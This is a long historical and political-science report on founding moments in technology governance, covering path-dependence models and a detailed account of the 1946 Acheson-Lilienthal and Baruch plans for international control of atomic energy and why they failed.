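# Missed and seized founding moments in the governance of past technologies: atomic energy, the internet and social media

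## What is a founding moment, and how can one tell whether it was open?

A founding moment is the period in which people set, or could set, the first lasting rules or institutions for a technology. A common claim in the history and politics of technology is that these periods decide who ends up in control. While an invention is new, a treaty or statute can still settle who may use it and on what terms. Some years later, the same rule is harder to adopt because governments and companies have made plans that depend on not having it. People who make this claim worry about concentrated control, in which one state, company or other body alone decides who may use a technology and how.

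Much of this report's argument relies on four cases. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have placed all dangerous atomic activities under a world authority, but the plan failed. In 1957 governments founded the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a much weaker body that promotes civilian nuclear work and checks that nuclear material does not go into weapons. In 1998 the US government began to hand the internet's naming system to ICANN, a new private non-profit corporation. In 2012 Facebook bought Instagram, a small photo-sharing service that might have become a rival, and US regulators allowed the purchase.

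Whether each of these was a real chance to shape control is harder to say than the usual retellings suggest.

### Critical junctures and path dependence

Political scientists call such periods critical junctures. Capoccia and Kelemen (2007), in *The Study of Critical Junctures*, define a critical juncture as a relatively short time in which people's choices are much more likely to affect a given outcome than before or afterwards. Whether a period counts as short depends on the outcome, so a decade of upheaval can be a juncture for something that happens a century later but not for something that happens the next year. One also has to name the institution, because a period that is critical for one institution can leave related ones unaffected. The definition does not require change, so a period in which the actors seriously considered an alternative and rejected it is still a juncture. Capoccia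 and Kelemen warn that scholars who study only the junctures that ended in change bias their findings.

Early choices last because of path dependence, the process by which they make later alternatives harder to adopt. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, links it to increasing returns, where each step along a path raises the benefit of staying on it compared with leaving, so another step in the same direction becomes more likely. For example, the economic historian Puffert, in *Path Dependence*, traces the standard railway gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches to the engineer George Stephenson, who kept the width he knew from coal tramways near Newcastle. Most engineers came to favour broader track, but new lines had to connect with old ones, and more than half of the world's railway routes now use Stephenson's width.

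The economist Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, built a small model of the process, which Puffert illustrates with numbers. Two techniques, A and B, compete for users, half of whom prefer A and half B. At the start, a user's preferred technique is worth 10 to them and the other is worth 8. Each technique's value rises by one for every ten people who have already adopted it. Users arrive in random order. While the two techniques have similar numbers of adopters, everyone chooses the one they prefer. Once A leads by more than 20 adopters, even users who prefer B do better with A, and every newcomer picks it.

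Suppose that B has stalled at 60 adopters and a government wants to keep it alive. When A has 120 adopters, a user who prefers B gets 20 from A and 16 from B, so a subsidy of slightly more than 4 wins that user back. When A has 500 adopters, the gap is 42, so the same result takes about ten times the subsidy. A window here means the limited time in which the actors of the day could win a given change at a cost they could bear.

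The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected that people are less passive than this. If someone can see that B would be better in the long run, B's owner can sell it below cost at first and recover the money later. Puffert answers that people usually cannot see this when products are new and unproven. He adds that path dependence also decides who wins and who loses, even where neither outcome is more efficient overall. This second point matters more for the question of control.

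### The urn

A still simpler model, the Pólya urn, shows how much timing can matter. The urn starts with one red and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats. Red stands for rules that spread control and black for rules that concentrate it. Adding one extra red ball at the start raises the red share from 50% to 66.7% (two balls in three). Adding it when the urn already holds fifty of each colour raises the share to only 50.5% (51 in 101).

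Later draws neither enlarge that difference nor shrink it, on average. Say the urn holds *n* balls, of which *r* are red. The next draw is red with probability *r*/*n*, which makes the red share (*r*+1)/(*n*+1). Otherwise it is black, with probability (*n*−*r*)/*n*, and the share becomes *r*/(*n*+1). Weighting the two results by their probabilities gives

*r*(*r*+1)/*n*(*n*+1) + (*n*−*r*)*r*/*n*(*n*+1) = *r*(*n*+1)/*n*(*n*+1) = *r*/*n*.

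Red's expected share after any number of further draws equals its present share. The early ball therefore raises red's expected final share by 16.7 percentage points, and the late ball raises it by half a point. The early ball raises red's chance of ending with a majority from 50% to 75%, while the late ball raises it from 50% to 54%.

Even if red gets the early ball, it still has a one-in-four chance of ending in the minority. An urn that starts with one ball of each colour can settle at any ratio (Page, 2005, *An Essay on The Existence and Causes of Path Dependence*).

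### What the urn leaves out

Pólya's urn leaves out the possibility that one side fights back when the other gains. Page describes a variant in which each ball drawn is returned along with an added ball of the opposite colour, as when a success for one camp stirs the other to greater effort. That urn always drifts towards an even split. An extra red ball at the start soon makes almost no difference. By the time the urn holds a hundred balls, the expected red share is down to 50.01%. Rivalry between great powers may well resemble this variant more than Pólya's version.

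The urn also leaves out the role of powerful actors, because it represents politics as an accumulation of small accidents. Arthur gives the example of an island where cars have just arrived and drivers may choose either side of the road. A dog running out at the wrong moment might lead the whole island to drive on the left. Capoccia and Kelemen reply that in Europe a few powerful actors decided the matter. Paris adopted an official keep-right rule in 1794, and Napoleon's conquests spread it to countries from Belgium to Poland. A few powerful actors probably decided most founding moments in technology too, so their interests are important to examine.

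The urn model also leaves out shocks. A war or a scandal can wipe out most of the effect of earlier choices, and a late choice then matters as much as an early one. The political scientist Margaret Levi, whom Pierson quotes, prefers the image of a tree to that of a path. A climber tends to follow the branch she started on, but she can climb across to another, and has to if hers dies.

The most awkward omission from the ball analogy is ignorance. Whoever holds the spare ball knows which colour they want, but people at the start of a technology often do not know what outcome they want. Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, called this the dilemma of control: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism*, 2018). By the time the need is plain, the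 technology is so embedded in economic and social life that change is slow and expensive. His example was the car, whose design and use a government could easily have altered in 1908, when nobody could have predicted the air pollution. Rather than rely on better forecasting, Collingridge wanted people to make decisions they could later reverse or correct.

*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, argues that experience refutes the extreme version of the dilemma, in which every founding moment would be useless. Regulators have done well where the technology was new but the harm came through familiar channels, such as smoke or waste. They have also done well with civil aviation and civilian nuclear power, where the danger is concentrated in a limited number of facilities with competent operators. They have done worse with diffuse, loosely defined capabilities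 and with harms that depend on how people respond to an invention. By these criteria, atomic energy was a comparatively favourable subject for early rules, at least on the technical side, and social media was an unfavourable one.

### Policy windows

Even when people know what they want, somebody in office has to act. The American political scientist John Kingdon called the brief opportunity to do so a policy window. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) explain in *Multiple streams analysis* that, in Kingdon's theory, three things have to coincide: policymakers are paying attention to a problem, a workable solution exists, and they have both the motive and the opportunity to choose it. Attention shifts quickly and solutions take a long time to mature, so the solution usually has to be ready before the crisis that makes people want it. Most windows close unused. A founding moment can last for years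 and contain several policy windows, or none.

Kingdon wrote about how issues reach the agenda of the US federal government. *Alive and Kicking at 40* (Zohlnhöfer and Herweg, 2024) describes how later scholars extended his theory to cover how proposals are adopted. In their version, political leaders look for a majority and use concessions, package deals and manipulation to win over the actors who hold a veto, or to get round them. Dealing with such actors is most of the difficulty in an international negotiation, where any major power can stay out.

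### Four tests for an open window

These ideas reduce to four questions that one can put to any supposed window.

1. Was a workable proposal on the table?
2. Would those with the power to block it have accepted it?
3. Did anyone know enough to choose it?
4. Would it have lasted?

A proposal counts as workable if somebody had drafted it in enough detail for a government or company to adopt it, so a hope expressed in a speech does not qualify. Kingdon's list of what helps an idea survive is a reasonable guide: technical feasibility, tolerable cost, and acceptance by specialists, the public and elected politicians.

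Whether a party would have accepted a proposal is harder to judge, because public refusals are often bargaining positions. What the party that refused wrote in private and what it was building at the time are better evidence. The answer also depends on which concessions would have changed its mind, and whether the proposers could have offered them without losing support at home.

The early internet shows how badly even experts can misjudge a technology's growth. Malcic (2016), in *The problem of future users*, quotes a 1982 memo by the engineer David Clark, written when the internet had no more than 25 active networks. Guidelines then told designers to allow for about 1,000 networks, which Clark reckoned at 25,000 computers. Few people understood the network better than Clark, yet the planning figure was far too low. It is therefore fairer to ask whether people had good reason, given what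 they knew, to prefer the rule than to expect a correct forecast. Malcic also argues that the first phase of a path is "never open", since earlier systems already constrain designers. That seems right as a warning against imagining a blank slate, though designers can still choose among the few options they have.

Duration also matters, because a rule that fails in its first crisis constrains nobody for long. Capoccia and Kelemen propose a rough, two-part score for how critical a juncture was. The first part is the rise in the probability of the outcome, divided by one minus the natural logarithm of the final probability. A decision that raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.6 scores 0.33 on this part. A decision hours before the event that raises it from 0.9 to 0.95 scores only 0.05, even though it comes much closer to the outcome. The second part grows with the length of the effect relative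 to the length of the juncture. They intend the score as an aid to thought and do not expect historians to calculate it, which is sensible because the probabilities are unknown.

A window has to pass all four tests. If one is 70% confident that it passes each test, given that it passed the earlier ones, the chance that it passes all four is about 24%. Anyone who treats a good proposal in the archives as sufficient evidence of a lost chance will therefore count far too many.

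### Judging what might have been

Saying that people missed a window is a counterfactual claim about what would have happened if one thing had been different. Capoccia and Kelemen recommend the minimal-rewrite rule, which is to change as little of the record as possible and to prefer options that the actors had available, considered and only narrowly rejected. Supposing that US regulators had challenged the purchase of Instagram changes one decision by a few officials, whereas supposing that Stalin had trusted the Americans changes a man's character and much of the history behind it. The imagined choice should also fit what is known of how such actors behave. The chain of consequences should be short, because the assumption that everything else stays the same becomes less plausible with every year. Such claims can rest on evidence because, as Capoccia and Kelemen observe, sources can document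 options that people discussed and rejected as fully as those they chose.

Some outcomes are overdetermined, meaning they had several causes, each enough to produce them. If each of two governments would have blocked a treaty on its own, persuading only one of them would not have saved the treaty.

Hindsight distorts judgements about whether a moment was open in two ways. It makes the outcome look inevitable, so real alternatives are overlooked. It also makes the danger look obvious, because everyone now knows what a small company became or how an arms race went. The remedy for both is to read the record in chronological order and ask what a given official knew and could choose on the day of the decision.

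A window was missed if a proposal would have passed all four tests but nobody carried it through, whether because of delay, poor tactics or lack of interest. It was seized if people adopted the proposal and it lasted. Seizing a window does not necessarily spread control, because people who want to concentrate control can use the same opening. A window was never open if the proposal would have failed any of the tests at the time, however attractive it looks now. Missed windows are a reason to have drafts ready and move faster. When a window was never open, moving faster would have achieved nothing unless someone had first changed what the blocking parties wanted or what anyone knew. Real cases seldom fit neatly into one category, mostly because there is little evidence of what an opponent would have accepted, so the verdicts have to be matters of degree.

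## What would the Baruch Plan have done, and how did it fail?

Of the four tests for an open window, the Baruch Plan comes closest to passing the first, which requires a workable proposal. The Americans had a draft that was more detailed than those from most supposed founding moments.

In January 1946 the United Nations set up an Atomic Energy Commission (UNAEC) to propose a scheme of international control, which then meant placing atomic energy under a treaty or world body with power over states. Secretary of State James Byrnes asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to prepare the American position, and the committee passed the detailed work to five consultants. David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government-owned power agency, chaired the group. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that designed the bomb, was the main technical adviser, and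 the other three were senior executives from Monsanto, General Electric and New Jersey Bell Telephone. In March, after about seven weeks of work, they set out their scheme in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), which became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. They offered it as a starting point, and Baruch built on it.

### Why the consultants gave up on inspection

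The obvious idea in 1945 was to outlaw the bomb and send inspectors to check that nobody was building one. The consultants started with this idea too, but unanimously abandoned it because atomic power needs the same mines and refineries as a bomb, and much the same plants. A bomb needs either uranium-235, which a plant has to separate from ordinary uranium, or plutonium, which a reactor makes from uranium. An inspector visiting a national reactor would find nothing illegal, so he would have to work out what the owners intended to do with the plutonium.

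The practical difficulties were as bad. Barnard and colleagues cite an estimate that a single plant of one type used to separate uranium-235 would need 300 inspectors. Besides checking meters, inspectors would need to track the whereabouts of scientists and probably of students. Few able people would want such a dreary job, and those who took it would fall behind the field and be unable to look for processes they had never heard of. Each government, suspecting its rivals of cheating, would also have a reason to start a secret programme.

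The consultants proposed changing what counted as an offence. If only a world body could lawfully mine uranium, any other mine would be a violation whatever its stated purpose, so inspectors would no longer have to prove intent. The same would apply to plutonium reactors and separation plants. Some inspection would still be needed, mostly to search for undeclared ore. If the world body suspected a site it had no right to enter, it might take its evidence to the International Court, which could ask the government concerned to allow inspectors in.

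### What the Authority would have owned

The consultants called this body the Atomic Development Authority. It would have owned or leased every useful deposit of uranium and of thorium, a metal that can yield bomb material once there is uranium to start the process. It would have mined and refined the ore and run all the plants that separate uranium-235 or make plutonium, including the American ones at Oak Ridge and Hanford. Only the Authority would have researched atomic explosives, so that no government could find a shortcut to the bomb before the Authority knew of it.

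States and private firms would have kept the rest: radioactive tracers for medicine and science, small research reactors and, after some years, power stations running on fuel leased from the Authority. The consultants estimated that every kilowatt from those stations would require about one more from the Authority's own plants, which would have made the fuel. About half of all atomic power would therefore have stayed an international monopoly.

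The plan to leave power stations in national hands depended on "denatured" fuel. The consultants believed that the Authority could contaminate uranium-235 or plutonium so that it would work in a reactor but not in a bomb, and that reversing the process would take a large plant and great skill. They thought a government that seized the fuel of one power station might need two or three years to make a few bombs. They were mistaken about denaturing. Wu (1972), in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for the US Congress, noted that a quarter of a century later nobody had demonstrated it in practice, and Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call it technically impossible. Without denaturing, a national power station is a dangerous plant by the consultants' own definition, so the Authority would have had to run every one or fall back on inspectors.

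Wu points out that prospectors also later found uranium where nobody had expected it in 1946. This would have made the mines harder to control. A charter signed that year would have needed major changes within a decade or so. The consultants partly expected this, and wanted the Authority to keep updating which work it classed as safe and which as dangerous.

### One body in control

The plan would have replaced one concentration of control with another. Once it was fully in effect, the Authority would have held the world's bomb material, the plants that made it and the only lawful weapons laboratory.

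The consultants relied mainly on geography to protect against a government seizing the Authority's plants. In 1946 the plants at Hanford and Oak Ridge and the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos were all in the United States. The Authority would spread its plants and stockpiles among countries to keep a "strategic balance". Nobody imagined that it could defend them by force, and a UN guard would have been only a token. But if one government seized the plants on its soil, the others would have similar plants on theirs. The consultants thought that the government that seized them would then need a year or more to make enough bombs to affect a war, provided that the Authority had kept its stockpiles small.

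They had less to offer against abuse by the Authority itself. They wanted to limit its monopoly to what security required, recruit its staff from many nations and have a UN organ, perhaps the Security Council, oversee it much as congressional committees oversee American agencies. They left the charter for others to write. By 1947, Wu reports, the UNAEC had got somewhat further. The Authority would hold its property in trust for the member states, and the treaty would set the principles for distributing plants and stockpiles. That would have taken one of the most dangerous decisions away from the Authority's managers, but it would not have helped a country that was permanently outvoted, as the Soviet Union could realistically expect to be in any UN body of the time.

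### What Baruch changed

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American case. Baruch did not want merely to relay the consultants' proposal. His speech to the UNAEC on 14 June 1946, reprinted in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), kept the outline of their scheme but made important changes to it.

The best-known change was Baruch's demand for quick and certain penalties for five offences, ranging from illegal possession of a bomb to wilful interference with the Authority's work. Under the UN Charter, any of the five permanent members of the Security Council could veto such penalties, and Baruch wanted no veto for these offences. According to Wu, the Acheson and Lilienthal groups unanimously opposed adding sanctions. They admitted that their plan was only a warning system and argued that absolute security was unattainable.

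Baruch also gave private industry a larger role. Mining executives had lobbied him against international ownership, and the mining engineer on his own team doubted that anyone could manage all the world's ore. Baruch therefore offered the Authority "dominion" over uranium and thorium, a deliberately loose word. A later American memorandum gave the Authority ownership of the metals once they were produced, but left the mining to national operators under its supervision. This made the plan more complicated, because a working mine would no longer prove a violation and someone would have to check the operators' records. Acheson warned Baruch's team that the Russians would not accept more inspection in place of ownership.

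Zaidi and Dafoe count a third change, an early survey of raw materials that would have exposed Soviet uranium deposits. Baruch did put the survey among the Authority's first tasks, but the consultants had already done the same and called control of raw materials "the first job", so the problem did not originate with him.

### Who would have given up what, and when

The consultants had not wanted to write about stages, because they feared the subject would signal distrust of other nations, but Acheson's committee insisted. One of its members, the science adviser Vannevar Bush, had proposed a staged handover of his own in November 1945. He argued that the United States was sending its soldiers home while the Soviet Union kept large armies, so giving up the bomb in one step would leave the Soviet Union the stronger power. By April 1946 the US Army had discharged nearly seven million people.

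Nobody set dates. Acheson's covering letter, the consultants' last chapter and Baruch's speech together imply this order:

| Stage | What the United States would have given up | What the Soviet Union would have given up |
|---|---|---|
| Talks in the UNAEC | Some secret theory, enough for delegates to judge the plan | Nothing yet |
| The Authority opens and takes control of raw materials | Most of its remaining scientific secrets, and control of its own ore | The secrecy of its uranium deposits, entry for foreign geologists, and control of its ore |
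| The Authority takes over production | Industrial know-how and its monopoly of plants, as the Authority took over Hanford and Oak Ridge and built others abroad | The right to run such plants itself, and entry for the Authority's staff to run them on Soviet soil |
| The Authority takes over explosives | Bomb designs, weapons research and the bombs themselves | Any weapons research of its own |

Under the plan, the United States would give up its bombs last. Acheson's letter states that neither announcing the plan nor opening the Authority would oblige the United States to stop making bombs, and it leaves the date to a later American decision. Baruch promised that production would stop and existing bombs would be disposed of once control was in "effective operation" and penalties were in place. The consultants expected that to take years. In July Truman wrote to Baruch that the country should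 not throw away its gun until it was sure the rest of the world could not arm against it.

Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, attacked this arrangement in a letter to the president the same month. He argued that the Soviet Union had two bargaining cards, American ignorance of its research and of its uranium, and that the Americans wanted to see both at the start before deciding whether to continue. If Washington had walked away after the second stage, it would still have had its bombs, plants and weapons designers, and it would have gained a map of Soviet uranium. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto". The consultants had presented much the same fact to American readers as a reassurance, writing that if the effort collapsed the United States would "at all times be in a favorable position".

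If the United States had stopped halfway through the plan, it could not have taken back the secrets it had already disclosed. Acheson's committee thought that the first disclosures alone might save a capable rival up to a year in a five-year programme. Still, the Soviet Union bore more of the risk, and it had no date or trigger for the later stages that it could enforce. The UNAEC's majority later proposed that the Commission, where the Americans could count on most of the votes, should decide when one stage had ended and the next could begin. Soviet speakers were still quoting Acheson's letter in the UN General Assembly after three years of debate, though an opponent complained that they took it out of context.

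### Gromyko's answer

On 19 June the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the steps in the opposite order. A convention would first ban making or using atomic weapons, and states would destroy existing ones within three months. Each government would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would stay. One committee would work on exchanging scientific information and another on ways of checking compliance.

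The United States was the only country with atomic bombs. Under Gromyko's terms, it would have given up its chief military advantage within three months, with no inspectors in place and no certainty that an agreement on inspection would follow. Wu notes that Soviet negotiators conceded they could not guarantee one. The American fear of cheating was well founded, since the Soviet Union was secretly developing a bomb with information stolen from Los Alamos (Summerscales, 2026, *The Race to Nonproliferation*). Later Soviet offers went a little further by allowing periodic inspection of declared plants, but they ruled out resident inspectors and barely addressed hidden plants.

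Each government asked the other to give up its best protection first, the bomb for the Americans and secrecy for the Soviets. Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely, but according to the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, they did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable.

### The vote and the impasse

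In July Gromyko told a UNAEC committee that his government could not accept the American proposals, either as a whole or in part. The delegates turned to an easier question and asked a committee of scientists whether control was technically feasible. The scientists replied in the autumn that they knew of no scientific reason why it would not be, and declined to discuss the politics. Their answer did not help much. Most of their information came from the Americans, and the Soviet member considered it incomplete, so he called their conclusions hypothetical.

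In November the Commission decided to send a report to the Security Council by the end of the year. The decisive meeting took place on 30 December, and the Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946), cabled an account of it home that evening. Gromyko complained that the report did not place the control system within the Security Council's system, that it in effect rewrote the UN Charter's rules on the veto, and that it did not make a ban on atomic weapons the first step. He wanted to go through the American proposals item by item. The Australians accused him of throwing away six months' work, and Poland tried to delay. After lunch the Americans pressed for a vote. Ten members approved the report, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained.

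The cable shows that this vote took place in the UNAEC, although some later accounts, including Zaidi and Dafoe's, place it in the Security Council. The Council received the report afterwards and was still discussing it on 14 February 1947, according to the record of its *Hundred and Sixth Meeting* (1947). The location matters because the two abstentions blocked nothing in the Commission. Moscow could still refuse to sign a treaty, however, and a treaty without its signature would have been pointless.

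Baruch and his staff resigned after the vote. In March 1947 the Council sent the matter back to the Commission, where the Soviet Union proposed twelve amendments. One called for the destruction of all atomic weapons. The Americans answered that dismantling the casing would leave the dangerous material inside intact, and that the real issue was who would control that material. The Soviet delegate refused to discuss control apart from destruction, and the members could not agree on what "destruction" meant.

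A second report followed in September 1947, and this time the Soviet Union voted against it. The third, in May 1948, declared an impasse and recommended suspending the talks. In the Security Council that summer, the Soviet Union vetoed a resolution to approve the reports. The General Assembly endorsed the majority's plan in the autumn by 40 votes to 6, but the vote was not binding. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and further talks ended that November.

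### Did the veto matter?

Baruch argued for removing the veto because the world would have little time to respond to a violation. A country that seized one of the Authority's plants could have a bomb within twelve months, he said, and perhaps much sooner if it had prepared in secret. The world could not risk a long debate that the guilty country might then end with a single vote. His delegation added that states would be joining the scheme freely and would give up the veto only on atomic energy. Gromyko replied that agreement among the great powers was the basis of the UN system. The Americans were badly placed to dispute this, since they had strongly supported the veto when they helped to write the Charter. They had done so because the administration would not let the UN order American troops into action without US consent.

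Other critics thought the clause useless. They argued that only war was likely to stop a great power from building bombs, and that countries prepared to fight one did not need the Security Council's permission. Zaidi and Dafoe agree, calling the veto issue "probably strategically worthless". The American delegation nearly conceded the point in a memorandum of July 1946. Article 51 of the Charter already permits self-defence against armed attack, and the delegation suggested that an atomic treaty might define "armed attack" to include some of the preparations for one. Other countries could then have acted against a violator without a vote, and Baruch could have dropped his clause and lost little more than a formal verdict against the violator, which might have helped to rally hesitant governments.

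The clause probably did some damage in the talks. Bernhard Bechhoefer, a State Department official who worked on arms control at the time, thought it allowed the Soviets to oppose the plan "for the wrong reason", because they could defend the UN Charter instead of saying how much inspection they would accept. He also pointed to a Soviet amendment of 1947 under which the control body would decide by majority vote "in appropriate cases", though nobody found out which cases those were. Wu, who reports Bechhoefer's argument, blames Baruch for passing up this opening, although Baruch had resigned by then.

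Dropping the clause alone would not have produced an agreement. The veto was only one of Gromyko's three objections on 30 December, and another was the demand that the Americans disarm first. He also called international ownership "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable", and the Atomic Development Authority that the clause was meant to protect from a veto could not exist without ownership.

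## Could atomic energy have been put under international control between 1944 and 1946?

By 1946, international control was almost certainly out of reach. When Baruch spoke in June, the Soviet Union was ten months into a crash programme to build its own bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the US administration had by then given up whatever hope it had of a deal and was negotiating for propaganda. The chances in 1944 and 1945 are harder to judge, because nobody offered Stalin detailed terms in those years.

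Two governments had the power to block the Baruch Plan. The plan did worst on the second of the four tests, which is whether those with the power to block a proposal would have accepted it.

### What Stalin wanted

Stalin started a small atomic programme in late 1942 or early 1943, then reorganised and greatly enlarged it after Hiroshima. On 25 January 1946, a month after his government had agreed to set up the UNAEC, he met Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who directed the work. According to Kurchatov's handwritten notes, published in the Wilson Center's *Cold War International History Project Bulletin* (1994), Stalin told him to stop bothering with small-scale work and to proceed "on a Russian scale", without looking for the cheapest route. He also promised that several thousand scientists would live very well, with country houses and cars. One historian cited by Zaidi and Dafoe estimates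 that the Soviet programme cost more in absolute terms than the American one.

Stalin's crash programme does not prove that he would never have traded it away, since the Americans had one too and were officially offering to trade theirs. Private discussion of terms would be better evidence. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes the closest thing to that, a set of cables between Stalin and Molotov from the autumn of 1946.

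On 12 October Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation, warned Molotov that the Soviet position looked weak because it seemed to reject any verification. Stalin told an American journalist on 28 October that strict international control was necessary. The next day Molotov attacked the Baruch Plan at the General Assembly and proposed general disarmament and a ban on atomic weapons. On 7 November he cabled Stalin that the Americans were criticising these proposals for leaving out international control. He suggested adding a call for permanent control, with special inspection bodies, within the Security Council's system. Stalin agreed two days later. He asked only that inspectors for ordinary arms be kept separate from those for atomic energy, since the first group would be temporary and the second permanent.

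This was a real change in the Soviet position on paper, and it shows that Stalin would adjust his terms under pressure. But Molotov's reason was that the Soviet side was losing a public argument. The new bodies would have worked under a Council in which Moscow had a veto. In the cables that the Wilson Center describes, nobody discusses slowing the Soviet programme or which sites a foreigner might enter. The historian David Holloway, who wrote the commentary on them, points out that Stalin also wanted to deny the Americans any political gain from their monopoly. It therefore made sense to criticise their plan and offer a coherent alternative, whether or not he wanted an agreement.

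Forty years later Gromyko said more bluntly that he was certain Stalin would not have given up building his own bomb, and that Stalin "well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons". Gromyko had attended the UN talks, but he was speaking long afterwards, and Holloway warned in 1994 that Gromyko's memoirs need careful handling. Holloway also warned that single documents released from Russian archives can mislead without the files around them. In 1994 foreign researchers still had no access to the Presidential Archive, which held the most important papers on nuclear policy under Stalin. The case that Stalin would have refused any deal is strong, but it therefore rests partly on inference from what he built and whom he kept out.

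### What the Americans thought they had

Many American officials did not want to give up the bomb either. With the army shrinking, they saw it as the main defence of Western Europe against a Soviet invasion. Some also expected the bomb to make the Soviet Union easier to negotiate with on other issues. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, which built the bomb during the war, thought the country could safely give it up only once there was an enforceable way to outlaw war.

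They also thought the monopoly would last. A wartime joke in Washington was that the Russians could not smuggle in a bomb in a suitcase because they did not know how to make a suitcase. Groves told a government committee in 1945 that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to make a bomb, because he believed it lacked good uranium and precision industry. In 1948 he was still comparing the Soviet Union to an oxcart and the United States to an automobile. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

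This mistake made international control look like a much greater sacrifice than it was. An American who expected the monopoly to last twenty years would have thought that a treaty gave up five times as much as it really did. Because of secrecy, military planners in January 1946 assumed they had 196 bombs, when the true number was about seven. Truman was visibly shocked in 1947 when Lilienthal told him how few there were.

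The third test is whether anyone knew enough to choose the proposal, and the government was better informed than it appears. In September 1944, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran American wartime research, had estimated that another country could catch up in three or four years. The government had this correct estimate, but Groves's was more welcome. Even if officials had believed Bush and Conant, they might not have been more willing to sign a treaty, since some of them wanted to respond to Soviet progress by building more powerful weapons faster.

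### How much each side would have had to see

Even with better information, inspection would have remained a problem. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains why two governments can fail to agree on limits that would save them money and make both safer. A deal must let inspectors see enough to make cheating unattractive (the transparency requirement), but not so much that their own government would do better by breaking the deal and using what they had learned (the security requirement).

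Some invented numbers show how the two can conflict. Let *p* be the share of the relevant sites and activities that inspectors can see, and suppose it is also their chance of catching a violation. A secret bomb is worth 15 to a government that gets away with it, and being caught costs 10. The expected gain from cheating is

15(1 − *p*) − 10*p* = 15 − 25*p*,

which falls to zero when *p* is 60%. With any less visibility, cheating pays, so the other side will not trust the deal.

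Inspectors also learn things by accident, such as where the air defences are and how badly the factories work. Suppose that, at a visibility of *p*, this knowledge would be worth 20*p* to their government in a war or an arms race, while keeping the deal is worth 6. Once *p* passes 30%, the inspecting government gains by breaking the deal. One side needs at least 60% visibility and the other cannot safely allow more than 30%, so no deal would work for both, however skilful the diplomats are.

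In Coe and Vaynman's model, the conflict between the two requirements prevents a deal, and distrust alone does not. If inspectors learned nothing useful except whether the other side was cheating, *p* could be as high as needed and a deal would always exist, even if the temptation to cheat was enormous. A deal can also work without inspectors if spies or satellites supply the 60%. In the 1920s and 1930s, the great powers limited their battleships without inspectors because nobody can build a battleship in secret. They failed to limit aircraft and armies, which would have required inspectors, and Britain did not want foreigners to learn how low its military stocks were.

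Applying this reasoning to 1946, Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine an inspection scheme that would have shown the Americans enough without looking to Stalin like a threat to the survival of his state. Coe and Vaynman point out that the plants that make bomb material are large, slow and few, which makes them easier to watch than the workshops where people turn it into weapons. But the Soviet government hid the state of its economy, army and public opinion, so almost any visitor would have learned something valuable. American intelligence could not make up for limited inspection by watching from outside, and the Soviet test of 1949 took most of it by surprise.

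Under the international ownership the consultants proposed, inspectors could probably have proved a violation after seeing much less. But the Authority's foreign geologists and engineers would have travelled and lived in the Soviet Union, exposing far more of the country than occasional inspections would.

Stalin's fear of inspectors came not only from his character, since the Americans also worried that inspection would expose their secrets. A CIA report of 1951 advised limiting inspection to protect American information, even though inspection was the only way to be sure of Soviet compliance.

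These limits are partly matters of opinion, though, and opinions can change. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections at any time and place to police a ban on medium-range missiles. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually decided that they could not accept such inspections themselves. The two countries agreed on a ban in 1987. By then the Americans had devised a factory-gate sensor that showed only whether a missile was of the banned type. Soviet political leaders had also concluded that their generals' secrecy protected waste and incompetence more than military strength. Vaynman argues, according to the New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, that political upheaval at home, such as a change of leader, can make arms control possible between enemies. The Soviet position did change in 1955, after a change of leader, but by then both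 countries had the bomb.

### Earlier chances, 1944 and 1945

If 1946 was too late, an earlier approach might have found Stalin less committed. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who had escaped from occupied Denmark in 1943 and joined the Anglo-American project, urged one in 1944. He met Churchill in May and Roosevelt in August, and proposed telling the Soviet Union about the bomb and opening talks on control before anyone used it. *Bohr Letter to UN* (Bohr, 1950) reprints parts of his July 1944 memorandum, in which he warned that any temporary advantage might be outweighed by "a perpetual menace to human security". He expected that an early offer would build the trust that other post-war agreements would need.

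Bohr left his meeting with Roosevelt believing he had made an impression. In September, Roosevelt and Churchill met at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home in New York State, and initialled a short note, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944). "Tube alloys" was the British code name for the bomb project. In the note, they rejected the suggestion of telling the world about the project to seek an international agreement, and agreed that Britain and the United States would keep working together after the war. They also ordered enquiries into Bohr to make sure he leaked nothing to the Russians.

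Roosevelt did not show the note to any of his advisers. After his death, American officials could not find an authenticated copy, so Stimson, the Secretary of War, had to ask the British for a photograph of theirs. It came with a covering letter from Churchill, *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*. Bush suspected that Roosevelt was planning an Anglo-American monopoly, and was disturbed that the president had negotiated without consulting the Americans who had studied the question.

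At Stimson's request, Bush and Conant wrote a proposal of their own at the end of September. They wanted all countries to exchange scientific information freely under an international organisation, whose inspectors could enter any atomic laboratory, factory or military site. Neither Bush nor Stimson sent the proposal to Roosevelt, according to the Department of Energy's *First Steps Toward International Control*.

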